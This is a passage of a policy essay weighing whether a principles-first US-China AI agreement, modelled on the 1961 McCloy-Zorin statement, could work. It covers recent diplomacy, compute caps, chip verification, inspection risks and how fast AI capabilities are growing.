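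*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* includes a clearer argument for building on a principle, from Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University. China and the United States have already affirmed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Sun would extend this principle to other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and work out detailed ways to assess and control the risks. He thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to prohibit. On this view, a vague principle is useful because officials can then make it more precise.

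Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposes that the cooperation itself be reciprocal, confined to high-risk matters, and open to developing countries. On reciprocity, she says China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined on its own. American proposals for testing and inspection would face that objection whatever their technical merits.

Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and would start with narrow problems that both countries plainly share. Her proposals include technical exchanges on testing models, joint or parallel exercises, common terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. She worries that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. In a later article, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026),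 she argues that such practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

The strictest version of this position is an American proposal, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In it, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the two governments should not aim for a binding treaty "or even shared norms". They want specialists to meet regularly and compare how they test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how they reduce those dangers. Neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. Red lines might come later, once cooperation had restored some trust. They would keep export controls on chips out of the talks as a separate matter, and they warn against using safety discussions to limit the capabilities of Chinese models.

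Others want more from the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who would seek agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. They also cite the analyst Paul Triolo, who hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and autonomous military escalation.

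These writers mostly agree that the two governments distrust each other. Edelman, in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), describes the dialogue as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The writers differ on how to respond to this distrust. MIRI wants inspection strong enough to make trust unnecessary, while MacCarthy and Schonander want modest exchanges that might build some. Someone who favours principles first has to believe that a text agreed without inspection or exchanges will help to bring them about.

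### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this happened because Beijing seemed to regard the dialogue as one way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier climate talks, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

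In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It was not a formal agreement. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, each government had its own reasons for the policy and would have followed it whatever the other did. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce it. The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in Washington.

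Official talks restarted after Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed there only to hold talks, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Some news aggregators wrongly reported that the two had signed an AI pact. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported that the summit closed without a signed framework, and that Trump, when asked which guardrails he meant, answered "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

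Triolo expected the first meeting to seek agreement on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. That would have meant starting with a definition, which negotiators leave until later in a principles-first agreement. The meeting took place in September 2026 as part of a round of trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

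Xi then paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI dialogue among the results, with another round in November and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The two governments published separate texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. They match almost word for word, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" throughout and the Chinese text uses "AI".

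"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Beijing did not use it in its own version. The term could cause confusion because MIRI uses "superintelligence" to mean something much narrower. As the administration uses the word, a ban on superintelligence would be a ban on AI.

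Berkowitz also noted that neither government had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Washington and Beijing have thus announced a hotline before agreeing on principles, whereas Washington and Moscow agreed on principles in 1961 and on a hotline in 1963.

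Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different commitments. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish might break the first commitment but not the second. He also did not explain what involvement requires. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved but has little control over the decision.

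The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military AI. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent described, but it is one leader's proposal and not specifically about weapons. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

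The two governments have an affirmation about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a planned incident channel and an American account of a promise about military AI. They have not published joint goals for limiting advanced AI or rules for negotiating limits, so they do not yet have a principles-first agreement as defined above. By early December, neither appeared to have announced that the dialogue's November round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs are the main unresolved issue.

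## Whether the 1961 record supports principles-first AI agreements

The case for settling principles first rests on four premises:

1. Rival governments can agree on ends before they agree on means.
2. Once they have published a text, its words narrow what they argue about later.
3. A published text keeps talks going and makes partial measures easier to reach.
4. Negotiators have time to fill in the limits and the inspection afterwards.

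A statement of principles that narrowed no disputes might still be worth publishing if it kept officials talking. But every version of the argument for settling principles first depends on having time to negotiate the hard parts later, because governments that begin with principles have put them off.

### Agreeing on ends before means

In 1961 McCloy and Zorin agreed on ends only by deleting the sentence about retained arms. A critic can fairly say they agreed only on the easy part. Both governments could accept inspectors going anywhere in a disarmed world, but they still disagreed about what inspectors could see before disarmament was complete.

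In the negotiators' defence, McCloy acknowledged in his letter to Zorin that the two sides disagreed about whether to verify the forces and weapons each country kept. The delegates who met in Geneva six months later knew they had to settle this question, but they never did.

Washington and Beijing would have more trouble naming a common end than the parties to a disarmament treaty, who could both aim for zero weapons. Neither government proposes to give up AI. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers the more modest aim of giving each country warning of the other's advances. Both would declare every training run above a set size. Daley thinks this could appeal to both as long as neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could prove decisive, the country in front would gain more from secrecy and would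 have little reason to sign. The two governments would need similar views of the race before they could share an aim, and negotiators cannot create those views by drafting an agreement.

### The AI equivalent of retained arms

McCloy's deleted sentence was about weapons a state still held. The AI counterparts are undeclared chips, prohibited work on declared chips, and research that needs few chips.

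Undeclared chips are the closest match. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals and concluded that, as the computing power needed for a violation shrank, enforcement would fail first in the search for hidden chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

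Satellite images reveal data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of what an observer could see, along with a rough calculation of how quickly a hidden cluster could break a cap on training. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power, and assumes each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak.

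| Hidden cluster | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | Very large cooling plant, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 chips | Cooling towers, unusual on a building that small | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 chips | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 79 years |
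| 100 chips | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 790 years |

MIRI proposes a cap of 10^24, while the loosest caps in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared are 10^27. A cluster of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could break MIRI's cap in a month but would need more than a lifetime to break the loosest ones. A looser cap is therefore much easier to verify. Like the Soviet offer of 1962 to let both sides keep some missiles, it reduces the advantage of a small hidden stock. However, it would also let developers legally train far more powerful models.

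The figure of 10,000 chips for reliable detection comes from a single open-source study, whose classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study's results apply only when nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Declared chips are easier to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise rates site inspection as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

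Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work, but both governments would have to trust the data centre where they did it. A simpler idea is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 could have fast links inside it and an outside link that is fast enough to send text to users but too slow for efficient training with other groups. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another method, in which inspectors record a hash (a short code that changes if the data change) of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator must later be able to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. This method applies only to data centres that inspectors already know about.

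Research that needs little computing power leaves almost nothing to inspect. If engineers found a training method that needs a tenth of the computing power, a run just below the cap could produce a model that used to require almost ten times the cap, and inspectors would record it as compliant. Daley adds that developers can gain capabilities without a new training run by giving a finished model more computing power to reason with. Governments could respond by lowering the cap, but smaller violations are harder to find.

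### Inspection as espionage

Khrushchev told McCloy that inspection before disarmament was intelligence-gathering, and the same complaint applies to AI inspections. According to Daley, a monitor checking a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Even summary reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. A government also has to consider what a rival might later use better AI to extract from stored data.

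Daley expects these fears to reinforce each other. A state that fears espionage will restrict what it hands over, so its rival will have more doubts about compliance, and the rival's domestic critics will demand more intrusive checks. A better monitoring system can make this worse if it is also better at spying. Daley wants systems that separate the finding on compliance from all other information and let the inspected state check what inspectors collected, but says it is conjecture whether such systems would work against a state adversary.

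The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so entangled that nobody can verify limits without exposing secrets. Inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's conventional forces, but inspectors examining an AI model might see algorithms and training data used throughout the economy and the military. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by running the two on separate hardware.

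Their objection is stronger against inspecting models than against counting chips, but a count can also be sensitive. Moscow had fewer missiles in 1961 than it claimed, and a country that is behind in chips has a similar reason to hide how many it has.

### The charge that China would sign and cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that an agreement would favour China. They say American law would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. China is behind in models and chips, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knowingly left unpunished, and the Soviet record on nuclear treaties. They consider meaningful verification almost impossible, since the same model can write a legal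 brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". Dodge and Hochberg note that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.

Scher and Thiergart also assume that a well-resourced state will try to cheat. They look for ways to catch it, so that an agreement can rest on "distrust and verify". It would then matter less whether Chinese courts enforced the treaty, because foreign inspectors would check the chips directly.

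Dodge and Hochberg also weaken their own case. They want export controls to cover chips already in circulation as well as new ones. If Western governments could find and control those chips for an embargo, they could use much of the same information to verify a treaty. The smuggling that Dodge and Hochberg describe would hinder both policies.

The reply from Scher and Thiergart is still incomplete. They say most of the methods they describe need years of research, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. A statement of principles alone avoids the problem because it sets no limits that either country could break. However, one government could restrain its developers because of the statement while the other does not.

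### Agreed words and "strategic stability"

The Joint Statement narrowed some disagreements, since the Soviet and American plans of 1962 both included stages, an international inspectorate and a peace force. But it did not narrow the dispute over retained arms, and it gave each side new grounds for accusing the other of bad faith.

A promise of effective verification doesn't settle how much verification is enough. Daley points out that in the test-ban talks, neither Khrushchev's offer of three inspections a year nor the American demand for seven came from a technical expert. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate. Opponents of a ban also warned that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work in practice depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents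 could emphasise the ones that made cheating look easiest. AI negotiators would have similar arguments about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how reliably, and how soon.

Governments can endorse the same diplomatic phrase but interpret it differently. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, both governments endorsed "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*. The White House linked the phrase to fairness and reciprocity, and emphasised purchases and new boards for trade and investment. In Washington, "strategic stability" often means reducing risks between rivals. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also linked it to keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests". Xi called Taiwan the most important issue in the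 relationship, but the White House fact sheet did not mention it.

An American arms sale to Taiwan or a new restriction on chips could therefore violate strategic stability as Beijing defines it but not as Washington does. Each government could then accuse the other of misusing a phrase that both had endorsed.

Liu nevertheless calls the ambiguity "mutually useful" and thinks the summit gave the two governments a mechanism and a vocabulary for managing their rivalry. A vague phrase can be useful if it lets officials meet. Each government could reduce the later damage by publishing its interpretation of the phrase, as McCloy did. They would still disagree, but neither could claim to be surprised by the disagreement.

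### Statements, crises and partial measures

The Joint Statement helped restart the disarmament talks, but the two governments did not agree on the hotline or the test ban in the 13 months between the statement and the Cuban missile crisis. They agreed on both within ten months after the crisis, which had exposed how slowly their leaders exchanged messages. Both governments also had their own reasons to stop testing in the atmosphere, including public alarm about fallout and a wish to make it harder for other countries to build nuclear weapons. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws on this period to argue for a new détente based on AI arms control, and he also places the test-ban and non-proliferation treaties after the crisis.

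The best case for the Joint Statement is that it helped governments prepare. A crisis can make leaders want an agreement, but they can act faster if officials have one ready. Three months before the crisis, both disarmament plans already had a clause on rapid communications between leaders, and delegates were meeting in Geneva, where they could take up the idea. But the detailed plans helped governments prepare more than the principles did. Washington had promised its first plan within days of the Joint Statement and could have published it without the statement.

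The United States and China have announced an AI incident channel without agreeing on principles first, so partial measures evidently do not have to wait for such agreement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think it may be too early for AI arms control. They point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits.

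Daley proposes that experts test monitoring systems together before treaty positions harden. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators later included its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Joint tests would also keep the two sides talking and give them evidence about verification, the question McCloy and Zorin put off.

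### Six doublings in 22 months

About 22 months passed between the Joint Statement and the partial test ban. AI can change a great deal in that time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

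If the length of task a model can do doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about six times in 22 months, a 64-fold increase. Public models can now do tasks of up to about 27 hours, by METR's measurements, so their successors could do tasks of about 1,700 hours, or ten months of full-time work. This extrapolates a trend from mostly software tasks, and the trend may not last. The same calculation gives a factor of several million over the 81 months between the Joint Statement and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is not a realistic forecast.

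*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that analysing METR's data in different ways changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although the horizon estimates were much less certain. If the doubling time were 10 per cent longer or shorter, the time horizon would increase between about 47-fold and 110-fold over 22 months.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more basic objection that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly than the extrapolated one. But even if horizons in real work took twice as long to double as METR estimates, they would grow eightfold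 in 22 months.

Supporters of settling principles first can reply that a short text takes little time to negotiate. McCloy and Zorin needed three months, which is less than the time METR estimates it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double, and engineers can develop inspection methods while diplomats talk. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developers could probably design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. This reply holds only if governments pay for that research in the meantime. The two decades that the Group of Scientific Experts took would be far too long.

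Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests a different way to leave details for later. For a fixed period, governments would cap the computing power used for training while a new organisation worked out when they could safely relax the cap. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Setting the cap first matters because it would stay in force while officials argued. The delegates in Geneva in 1962 had no such limits, and both sides kept building missiles during the talks.

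### Where the comparison with 1961 is weak

The American and Soviet governments controlled their nuclear weapons directly, so when they agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, they could order the tests to stop. Private companies develop most advanced AI, and Daley notes that laboratories, cloud providers and chip makers would have to carry out much of any agreement. The US government has been reluctant to give itself the necessary powers. In March 2026, as Ferguson recounts, the White House urged Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. In June, Trump signed an order asking some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. An American president could sign a statement of principles now, but would probably need new laws to enforce limits on training.

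Civilian uses make the goal of an AI agreement harder to define than that of missile disarmament. States could in theory abolish every long-range missile without disrupting hospitals or banks, but the computers that train a dangerous model may also run commercial products and medical research. Negotiators would therefore have to separate prohibited work from useful work on the same machines. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Researchers have no comparable test that shows conclusively whether an AI model is dangerous.

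AI is also changing while governments negotiate. Nuclear weapons changed over decades, so a missile that delegates counted in 1962 was much the same weapon a year later. A cap on computing power can become ineffective within a year, even if everyone complies with it.

Verification is easier in one respect for AI chips than it was for missiles. In 1961 the Americans had no way to follow every Soviet missile from the factory without entering the Soviet Union. Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, most of them outside both the United States and China. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could start tracking new chips at those companies before China agreed to admit inspectors, though they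 would still have to find the chips already sold.
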